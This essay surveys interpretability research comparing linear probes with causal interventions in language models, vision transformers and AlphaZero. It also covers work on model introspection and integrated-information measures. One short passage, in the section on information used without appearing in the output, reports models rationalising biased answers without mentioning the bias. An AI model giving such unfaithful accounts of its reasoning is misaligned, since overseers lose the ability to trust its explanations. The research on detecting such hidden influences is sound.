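A disagreement between a probe and an intervention is most informative when both examine the same property in the same network. Nine recent studies make that comparison, all of them preprints with no journal or conference acceptance listed. Several found that a probe could easily read a property, but that editing the representation along the probe's direction hardly changed the output. An edit can fail even when the network uses the property, so whether these results show that the property is unused depends on the controls.

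### Readable information with little effect

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took apart a truth probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. The prompts told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and the probe still ranked true statements above false ones 98% of the time. To divide the activations into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and this dictionary had 16,384 of them. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i, the probe's weighted sum is approximately

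w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w · d_i, which measures how strongly the probe responds to a feature. The other used the gradient of logit("True") − logit("False"), which measures how strongly the model's answer responds to a small change in the feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this is more than the two or so expected by chance.

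The researchers then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, a figure reached by removing 54 of them. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. With 16 features in each group, the shared features changed 12.1% of answers and those most aligned with the probe changed 6.1%. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, shared features changed 12.2% and probe-only features 8.5%. Shared features had the larger effect in every comparison, but the gap in the last two was smaller than the gap between 27% and 6%.

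Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the answers do depend on that direction. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features account for most of this effect. However, removing the 16 shared features changed the probe's output by only about 5%, while removing the features most aligned with the probe changed it by 16%. The shared features therefore probably affect the answer mainly through parts of the activations that the probe doesn't read. The experiment does show that a feature's contribution to a probe is a poor guide to its contribution to the answer.

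Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found even less effect in a study of risky choices. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett looked for a representation of the difference between open and settled outcomes in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller Google model. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average activations for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The settled version scored higher along the resulting direction in 91% of another 756 pairs, and in 81% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment risk.

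Pushing the activations along this direction had no consistent effect on the model's wagers, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. At four strengths, the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs. It also rose by 12 francs when the researchers pushed in the opposite direction, and the median change was zero every time.

This result is hard to interpret without knowing how much a perfect edit would change the wager. The natural comparison is the difference between the model's wagers on the two versions of a prompt, which may be small. Within pairs, the difference in the probe's reading had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference in the wager. Whether an outcome is settled may therefore have little effect on the model's wager.

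Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. Editing towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and editing the other way lowered it to 12.0%. Even without an edit, the model was right only 52% of the time, and some prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice. Since the edit barely changed the model's answers about whether an outcome was settled, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence that the wagers don't depend on whether the outcome is settled.

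In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) found a gap between what linear probes could read from language models and what the models answered. They gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two elements were related, with eight options such as "parallel", "tangent" and no constraint. They scored the probes and the answers by macro-F1, which combines the share of true cases found and the share of answers that are right for each option, then averages across options. On 2,000 held-out pairs per model, the probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344, with chance at 0.125.

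Part of the gap came from the models' preference for certain labels. Mistral-7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples while the models were given none. Decision trees trained on the sketches' raw numbers scored about 0.70, so a good probe score shows only that the activations represent the relation in a form that a linear classifier can use.

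Liang and colleagues then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel". At the greatest strength, the models' answer changed to "parallel" in 0% to 7.0% of cases. Random directions changed it about as often, in 0.5% to 8.2%. Their patching experiment had a larger effect, but on the probe's answer rather than the models'. They added noise to one element of the sketch, restored that element's normal activations at a later point and checked whether the probe's answer recovered. At layer 4, it recovered in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that early activations supply the information the probe detects, but not that the model uses that information to answer.

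*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) also found that a probe's direction failed to change answers, in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on Italian and English. When a question assumed something false, such as the wrong painter for a well-known picture, the model answered as if it were true for 18 of 25 facts. A linear probe trained on 640 prompts about other facts distinguished false premises from true ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10.

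For the intervention, Davide and Collovà selected 25 prompts that led the model to give a false answer even though the correct word ranked among the top ten candidates at an intermediate layer. They removed one direction at a time from every position in layers 19 to 29. Removing the probe's direction never restored the correct answer and changed the text in only three cases. Removing the direction that promotes the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the correct word never restored it.

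Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe's direction has no causal control over the answer, but their test could hardly have detected such control. A model that recognises a false premise would presumably use that information to resist it, so removing the information should make the model accept more falsehoods. But the model had already accepted the false premise in all 25 prompts. A better test would be to remove the direction on prompts where the model corrects the premise and check whether it stops doing so. Davide and Collovà also removed the direction in layers where the probe was only about 61% accurate.

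### What unused information does for further training

The three-unit network shows how retraining can make a network use information it previously ignored. Suppose the network is retrained to output B instead of A, changing only the output weights. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the output's error times the unit's activation. The weight on h2 starts at 0, but h2's activation is not always 0, so training increases the weight until the network outputs B. A network without h2 would give the same answers today but could never learn B this way, so what a network uses now doesn't determine how it will respond to training.

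The sketches provide some evidence of this in language models. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on 400 examples with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. The models' scores rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. With the same 400 examples, decision trees on the raw numbers scored at most 0.484, while probes on the unchanged models scored 0.611 to 0.627.

These results fit the idea that the models learned to report relations that were already easy to read from their activations. But LoRA can also change the activations, as the researchers acknowledge, so the models may have learned to compute the relations in a new way. A more direct test would erase the relations from the activations throughout fine-tuning and measure how much worse the models learned.

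### Different places in the network

A probe and an intervention can also identify different parts of a network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count between one and ten black shapes. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes a vector of activations for each. It computes its answer from an additional vector, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches. This network counted perfectly on both the training and test images.

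| Activations | Middle layers: can a probe read the count? | Middle layers: does patching change the answer? | Final layers: can a probe read the count? | Final layers: does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches containing an object | Poorly | Yes | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS token | Yes, over 90% | No | Yes, over 90% | Yes |

Surprisingly, patching an object that appears in both images can change the network's answer. When one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A, copying A's middle-layer activations from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. A itself was the same in both images, so its activations must have carried some information about the rest of the scene. That information wasn't an exact count, because a similar swap from an image of three objects into an image of one gave 2 and never 3. Huang and Chang tested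 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern was general.

Both mismatches make sense if information moves from the object patches to the CLS token. After the last layer's transfer, the object patches can no longer affect the answer, however accurately they encode the count. When the CLS token is patched in a middle layer, later layers still add information to it from the object patches, so they can overwrite the patched count with the original one. Huang and Chang offer a similar account, which they call preliminary. Patching the CLS token in a middle layer and then blocking its access to the object patches in later layers could test this account. If it is right, the patch should then change the answer.

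Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a gap of seven layers between the best layer for reading a representation and the best layer for editing it. Their network has 48 layers and learned to predict the next turn on random walks through Manhattan, given an origin, a destination and the turns so far. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations when the walk was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the current intersection most accurately at layer 18, at 99.7%.

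They placed the network at an intersection X, one move from its destination, to test whether it uses the representation. They then subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for T, another intersection one move from the destination but requiring a different move. If the network uses the representation, it should now make the move that is correct from T. The edit worked best at layer 11, where it succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes. The success rate was 0% without an edit and 8.0% when they used the directions of random intersections instead.

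Layer 18 may be too late for the edit because the network has already begun to use its estimate of the position to choose a move. A researcher who made the edit where the reading was clearest would underestimate how much the network relies on that estimate. The network also encodes each intersection's latitude and longitude, which a linear reader can predict from the layer-6 directions with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the network uses those coordinates.

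### Different times in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed reading and editing through training, using snapshots of six Pythia language models. The models ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and the snapshots came from eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000. Four groups of tasks tested simple contrasts between possible answers. At every size, from step 1,000 onwards, a linear probe ranked positive examples above negative ones at least 99% of the time. The models' own answers improved more slowly. By the same measure, the largest model's answers rose from 52% to 91% over training, where chance is 50%.

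Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction and compared its effect with that of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training time, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 training steps, the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. In the fifth, the largest model at training step 8,000, it pushed the answer the right way, but this effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

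The paper's data hardly show representations becoming causal at all, although its subtitle claims that they become readable before they become causal. Even if no edit had any effect, we would expect about one of 48 results to exceed two standard deviations in the right direction by chance. Training may also contribute little to the early readability, since the property could come from the wording of the prompt. In the study of sketches, probes on networks with random weights scored between 0.475 and 0.546, well above chance. Measuring Pythia at step 0 would show how much training contributed.

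Xun also reports that the variable became much more prominent along the probe's direction during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, while the effect of the edit remained tiny. The edit had a fixed length, so it became smaller relative to the variable's natural variation as that variation grew. The tiny effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model increasingly ignored the variable. In the two largest models, measurement noise (about 0.03 logits) also exceeded the largest effect found in any model (0.016).

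### A decoded property that drives the output

The choice between "a" and "an" shows that a probe can find a direction the network uses. It depends on sound rather than spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They worked with embeddings, a language model's fixed vectors for words and word fragments.

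A linear probe was trained on roughly 9,000 embeddings for words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". A rule based on the first letter would misclassify every exception, such as "hour" and "university". The probe classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma.

To test use, Kim and Lee invented words by drawing 500 random embeddings with the same average and covariance as real ones. They removed each embedding's component along the probe's direction d, leaving z̃, and added back a chosen amount:

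z(α) = z̃ + αd

They then asked each model to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word. As α moved from the average for words beginning with a consonant to the average for words beginning with a vowel, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models couldn't have memorised an article for words that didn't exist, and nothing else about each word had changed.

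In ordinary writing, the model has to produce the article before the noun. Kim and Lee therefore trained a linear map to predict the activations that would produce the next word from those just before the article. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual word about 90% of the time. The map was reversible, so they could use it to find the direction at the earlier position that corresponded to the sound direction. They then replaced the component of the earlier activations along that direction with its average for the other article. At the best layer in each model, this changed the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases.

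Kim and Lee's edit had three advantages over those that failed. They chose a property that determines the right output, mapped its direction into the place where the model makes the choice, and moved the activations by an amount that occurs naturally. They also found that editing embeddings had similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French models.

### What a failed edit can mean

The small networks illustrate four explanations for an edit that doesn't change the output:

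- **The network doesn't use the information.** B in the three-unit network is an example.
- **The direction is wrong.** Someone might edit h3, the unused copy of A, instead of h1.
- **A second copy compensates.** In the OR network, h3 can do this for h1.
- **The edit leaves the normal range.** Suppose a later unit responds only when h1 is between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising h1 from 0 to 1 changes the output, but raising it to 3 doesn't.

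Random directions, a common control in these studies, can't distinguish between the four explanations. They show whether a successful edit works because of the direction chosen. If editing the chosen direction has no effect, all four explanations are compatible with random directions having no effect either.

Testing whether an edit used the wrong direction requires another edit in the same network. Beckmann and colleagues also edited along the directions of a trained linear probe. These edits succeeded in at most 59.0% of scenes at any layer they tested, compared with 93.0% for edits using the differences between averages. The probe identified the intersection with up to 98.1% accuracy, which gave little indication that its directions were worse for editing. Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes failed in the same way.

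A researcher can also replace the whole activation vector, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) does. The paper uses causal questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a stipulation that smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight language models, linear probes recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer on only 35% to 52.5% of the 80 questions.

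In layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, changing the activations along the direction that separates the two answers hardly affected the model's accuracy. But the output depends on that direction. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers, removing it reduced the KL divergence between the two outputs by 96.3%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Replacing the whole activation vector with one from a matching ordinary question corrected 57% of the model's 42 wrong answers.

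The full replacement shows that an edit at this location can change the answer, so the failure of the smaller edit doesn't show that the location is irrelevant. But the full replacement doesn't show that the original activations contained the right answer in a usable form, because replacing everything at the last word in layer 27 of a 28-layer model comes close to replacing the output.

Kim and Lee looked for a second copy of the information by removing the direction and training new probes, as in INLP. After the removal, neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe could detect how words sound from the embeddings. But a second copy may also exist at another token position. Walsh and Barkett edited only the last token, so later layers could still get the same information from earlier words. Even without a second copy, later layers may compensate for an edit through self-repair.

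The size of the edit also matters. In the Manhattan network, adding the direction for T once and subtracting the direction for X one and a half times succeeded in 82.5% of scenes. Subtracting the direction for X three times reduced the success rate to 49.0%. Testing several strengths guards against choosing a bad one, but if behaviour doesn't change at any strength, the reason could still be that the direction is wrong or that the network holds a second copy of the information.

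The table compares the edits that had little or no effect.

| Study | Did another edit in the same layers change answers? | Could a copy elsewhere compensate? | Evidence about the size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, features most aligned with the probe | Yes, removing shared features | Yes, they edited one layer | Answers stayed valid after removal of 13.9% of the activations' length |
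| Walsh and Barkett | Slightly, on a direct question | Yes, they edited one token in one layer | About a quarter of prompts lacked a valid answer before or after the edit |
| Liang and colleagues | They tried no other edit on the answers | Yes, they edited only the two elements | No reliable effect at five strengths |
| Davide and Collovà | Yes, removing the false word's direction | Less likely, they edited every position in 11 layers | Only 3 of 25 outputs changed |
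| Xun | Xun tried no other kind of edit | Yes, Xun edited one location | No effect at several strengths |
| Ding and Zhang, single component | Yes, replacing all activations | Less likely so close to the output | No reliable effect up to two standard deviations |

None of these results rules out every explanation other than the network not using the representation. The best-controlled failure comes from another experiment by Kim and Lee, who asked the models whether invented words began with a vowel or a consonant sound. Changing the embedding along the sound direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the yes-or-no answers. The same edits to the same words had changed the article, so their direction and size were adequate for at least one task, and the probes had found no second copy of the sound information in the embeddings.

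The most likely explanation is that the models use this information to choose an article but make little use of it when answering questions about pronunciation. They may instead be unable to answer such questions about invented words, in which case no edit to the sound would help. Comparing the models' answers about real words before and after the edit would settle this.

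## Information that only the network can use

A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly, as the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network did. This raises the question of whether some information could shape a network's behaviour even though no outside reader can extract it.

Strictly speaking, an artificial network can't contain information that only it can use, because anyone who has the weights and the activations at one layer can run the remaining layers and compute whatever the network computes from them. The claim only makes sense with a limit on what outsiders can do. It may mean that a stated class of readers can't extract the information, that the information matches no concept people have, or that it doesn't appear in the network's output. Each of these can hold without the others. For example, a linear probe might easily detect a chess idea that no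 human player knows, but nobody could label the positions needed to train the probe.

### Information that a class of readers misses

Suppose a layer has 20 units, each 0 or 1, and all 1,048,576 patterns are equally common. The later layers use a fixed table to give each pattern an output of 0 or 1, and each entry in the table was chosen by coin toss. A linear reader can predict the output barely better than chance, so the V-information for linear readers is close to zero. A reader that memorises every example does little better, because 10,000 examples cover fewer than 1% of the patterns and give no information about the rest.

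Intervening on the pattern reveals the dependence, because replacing it with a random one changes the output half the time. Researchers can therefore establish that a network uses information they can't yet read. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a table like this, since it favours rules that carry over from one input to another, but the example shows the need to compare what the later layers extract with what the probe does.

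The architectural bottleneck principle gives a probe the design of one of the network's components and leaves its weights free. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, derives the reader's weights from the network as well. Its method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how small changes in a layer's activations h at one position affect the final layer's activations at that position and later ones. The researchers average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

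J = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h ]

Multiplying J h by the model's output weights, after a normalisation step, then gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Each word therefore has a direction in the layer, and adding to the activations along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later.

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. To compare lens directions with directions found in a more ordinary way, they took 90 such prompts and found a direction for each unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the overall average. They then split each direction into a part that 25 lens directions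 could express and a remainder. The first part held roughly 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new step |
|---|---|
| Lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the averaged direction that the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of the averaged direction therefore contributes little to the answer, yet a probe could detect "spider" from that part alone.

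However, the researchers think the lens captures only some of the representations that the later layers respond to. The next layer's feedforward block, which processes each position separately, amplifies lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but in some layers it amplifies certain sparse-autoencoder features even more. What the lens picks out also depends on the prompts the researchers chose to average over, their linear approximation to the later layers, their vocabulary of single words and their limit of 25 directions.

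### Activation that known concepts leave unexplained

Researchers try to label the features of a sparse autoencoder with concepts, but these features never add up exactly to the original activations. The difference is a natural place to look for information that the network uses but people have no words for.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes two common measures of how much the features capture. One is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. The other, loss recovered, puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how well it predicts text. If L is the model's normal loss, L_r its loss with the reconstruction and L₀ its loss with the layer set to zero, then

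loss recovered = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L)

A high figure can be misleading because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much. Suppose L is 2, L_r is 2.2 and L₀ is 12. The reconstruction recovers 98% of the loss. If replacing the layer with the best constant gave a loss of 4, using that as the baseline would lower the figure to 90%. The rise in loss of 0.2 is the same in both cases, so researchers should report it too. An average can also hide a large effect on a few important words.

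Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector, the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A linear map from the original activations could predict about half of this vector and more than 90% of its size. The rest seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, yet it accounted for a proportional share of the rise in loss. The model's predictions therefore appear to depend on information that the autoencoder's features leave out, including the part that the linear map could not predict.

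How much they depend on it is less clear. As with ablation, unnatural activations may cause some of the damage, and self-repair may hide some of it. What counts as "unexplained" also depends on the dictionary of features, since a larger dictionary might cover some of what a smaller one leaves out.

The explained part may not help an outsider much either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations make a language model's behaviour easier to predict. An AI agent saw transcripts of the behaviour and had to estimate whether a proposed edit would change it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

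With a sparse autoencoder, the agent could inspect up to 32 positions at a time and see descriptions of the 15 most active features at each, but its predictions were no better than with the transcript alone. Two tools that describe activations in ordinary language didn't help either. Their outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly described one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not intervene on them, because intervening would have come close to running the test itself.

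### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The best evidence that a network has had concepts people lacked comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts absent from human play and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

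AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, on the assumption that some concept explained the preference. If z⁺ and z⁻ are a layer's activations at the same depth in the better and worse lines, they looked for the direction v with the smallest sum of absolute weights such that

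v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every depth, or with the sign reversed if the plan was to avoid something. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, separated by 75 rating points, disagreed about the best move.

They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether its choices improved in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they recorded activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

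Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles at each stage | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

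Together, the grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying AlphaZero's concepts and 24 afterwards. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero first attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn became a weakness that later justified giving up the queen. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four plans for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

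The grandmasters may partly have learned AlphaZero's general style of play, since no comparison group studied its solutions to unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison with the student networks, which improved more from positions chosen for the concept than from random ones. The grandmasters' later puzzles may also have been easier than the earlier ones.

The evidence that AlphaZero uses these directions is also indirect. Schut and colleagues showed that pushing activations along a concept's direction could improve AlphaZero's play, but they showed this for known strategic themes. The new concepts are linked to its behaviour through the method used to find them, which contrasted lines of play that AlphaZero selected with lines it rejected.

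If the result holds, only AlphaZero could use these concepts until someone extracted and taught them. The study could not have found a concept that can never be taught, because the teaching test would have discarded it. The researchers also chose to look for linear directions, to judge novelty against one collection of human games, and to use earlier versions of AlphaZero as students.

### Used without appearing in the output

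Information can also help produce a network's output without appearing in it. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer about legs, yet changing the network's representation of it changed the answer. *Verbalizable Representations* uses the term "J-space" for the part of the activations built from a few lens directions. It compares the J-space to the "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes a small selection of information widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In the models tested, the J-space explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than random directions would.

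To test how the J-space affects what Claude Sonnet 4.5 says, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped part of its representation of that item for the corresponding part of another item's representation, using edits of the same size inside and outside the J-space. The new item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they swapped the part outside it. The 5% rate fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their normal values.

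Other tasks didn't need the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the words of the question. When asked for the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The model could have taken the language from the passage, which wasn't edited, so this experiment doesn't show that continuing a text never relies on those directions.

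A second experiment avoids that problem by editing every position. The model continued a text whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires some record of how many characters the current line contains. The lens's top words included no numbers, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared among the top words, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently uses line length in one form to break lines and can convert it into another form to answer questions.

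In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was already about to produce, so that they wouldn't just block its answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step factual questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment and grammar hardly fell. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, since it could then keep the intermediate results in its text.

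These experiments mostly concern information that the model uses but doesn't mention, though it could if asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases closer to a real inability to report, in which models generally rationalised their biased answers without mentioning the bias. Even then, an outsider can detect the influence by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes.

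The lens determines what counts as inside the J-space. It covers only concepts that have a single-word name, and it is built from effects on words, so some connection with speech was guaranteed. It is more surprising that the same directions also carry silent reasoning. If the network can still do a task after these directions are removed, it may still be using the same information in a form the lens can't capture.

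### Predicting its own behaviour

If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict itself better than they can. The *privileged access hypothesis*, as stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that a model interpreting itself can use internal variables that an outsider who sees only its behaviour can't reliably recover.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained a second model, the outsider, on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on unfamiliar tasks. Neither model could write out any reasoning before answering.

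| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no further questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so it was evidently not just relying on memorised facts about its old behaviour.

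They suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then computes the property it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to pressure to change an answer. It predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

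A simpler explanation for the advantage is that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted others better the more similar they were, with no further benefit from being the same model. In Binder and colleagues' test, the prediction and the behaviour also came from separate runs, so a copy of Llama on another computer would predict Llama equally well without any access to the original's internal activity. The test therefore shows that a predictor with the same weights has an advantage over one that has seen only behaviour. An outsider with the weights could also run the model and predict its behaviour correctly every time.

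Other tests found no advantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's stated judgements about grammar matched its own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models'. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), four models judged whether a sentence was generated at a high or low sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did no better on their own sentences than on other models'. But this seems a poor test of access to internal states, because software applies the temperature to the network's scores after the network has computed them. The network's activations can therefore reflect the setting only through the words already chosen.

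An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations* tests more directly whether a model can access its own running state. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought. While it read this prompt, they added one lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", to its activations. The model reported the right concept in most trials. Ablating the 1% of attention heads that best relay lens directions between positions reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads didn't reduce it. Someone who read only the prompt couldn't have known the implanted word, but could have found it by applying the lens to the activations.

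### Information defined from the inside

All these tests rely on variables that someone outside the network has picked, such as a word, a chess concept or the second letter of a reply. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that information about such variables has meaning for the investigator but not necessarily for the system, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert objected to goals imposed from outside. She proposes measuring intrinsic information instead, a concept from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. This measures only how the state of one part of the system constrains the past and future states of other parts.

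If a part is in state m, then

cause information = D( p(past states | m), p(past states) )

effect information = D( p(future states | m), p(future states) )

where D measures the difference between two distributions. As with effective information, the researcher sets the system to all its possible states equally often, but the result is for one particular state instead of an average.

The four-unit network, whose output is h1 + 2·h4, shows what the definitions add. With the KL divergence as D and 0 and 1 as each unit's possible values, the results are:

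| Unit | Cause information | Effect information |
|---|---|---|
| h1, used | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| h2, copy of B | 1 bit | 0 |
| h3, unused copy of A | 1 bit | 0 |
| h4, dormant | 0 | 1 bit |

Only h1 has both cause information and effective information. Effective information on the output can't distinguish h1 from h4, but cause information can, because h4 is in the same state whatever the input was. Neither measure requires deciding in advance to look for A. In a deeper network, though, h3 could feed a unit that has no effect on the output. It would then have both kinds of information without affecting behaviour.

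The theory also has a measure of whether a system forms a single whole. This measure, Φ, is roughly the least information lost by cutting the system into parts. Φ is zero for any network that passes signals only forwards, including the four-unit network and a language model while it computes a single word. Albantakis compares two simulated creatures, or animats, whose tiny networks evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. One network has only forward connections and the other has feedback. Both perform perfectly, but only the one with feedback has a Φ above zero. Φ therefore doesn't measure how much information a network needs for its behaviour, and Albantakis doesn't claim that it does.

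She also raises an objection to saying that a system "has" its intrinsic information. The quantity compares the system's present state with all the states it might have been in, but the system is only ever in one state and has no access to the others. Even a record of its past would be part of its present state. She answers that intrinsic meaning comes from being the system, not from knowing anything about it. The calculation still requires an outside observer who can set every unit to every value, so in this sense intrinsic information is available to the observer rather than private to the system.

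The observer also has choices to make, including which units to count, how long a time step is and which distribution to use. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, replaced the evenly spread states with those a system actually enters, because nobody can put a brain into every possible state, and continuous variables have no unique even spread. They treat the system's present state as a message about its past. Their measure is

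Φ* = I(past; present) − I*(past; present)

where I* is the information that a decoder recovers if it wrongly assumes that the parts don't affect each other.

The choice of distribution can determine whether Φ* is zero. Take two units that exchange their values, 0 or 1, at every step. If all four combinations are equally common, the pair's present state gives 2 bits of information about its past state. Each unit's present value gives no information about its own past value, so Φ* is 2 bits. Now suppose the units always start out equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. They stay equal, and the present state gives 1 bit about the past. A decoder that treats each unit as having kept its value is always right, so Φ* is zero, even though the connections are the same.

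### Content from connections alone

Intrinsic information measures how much a state constrains other states, but not what the state represents. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to recover this content from a network's connections. A string of bits can be a picture or a song depending on the program that opens it, but if a network's own structure determines what its units represent, no outside convention should be needed to interpret them.

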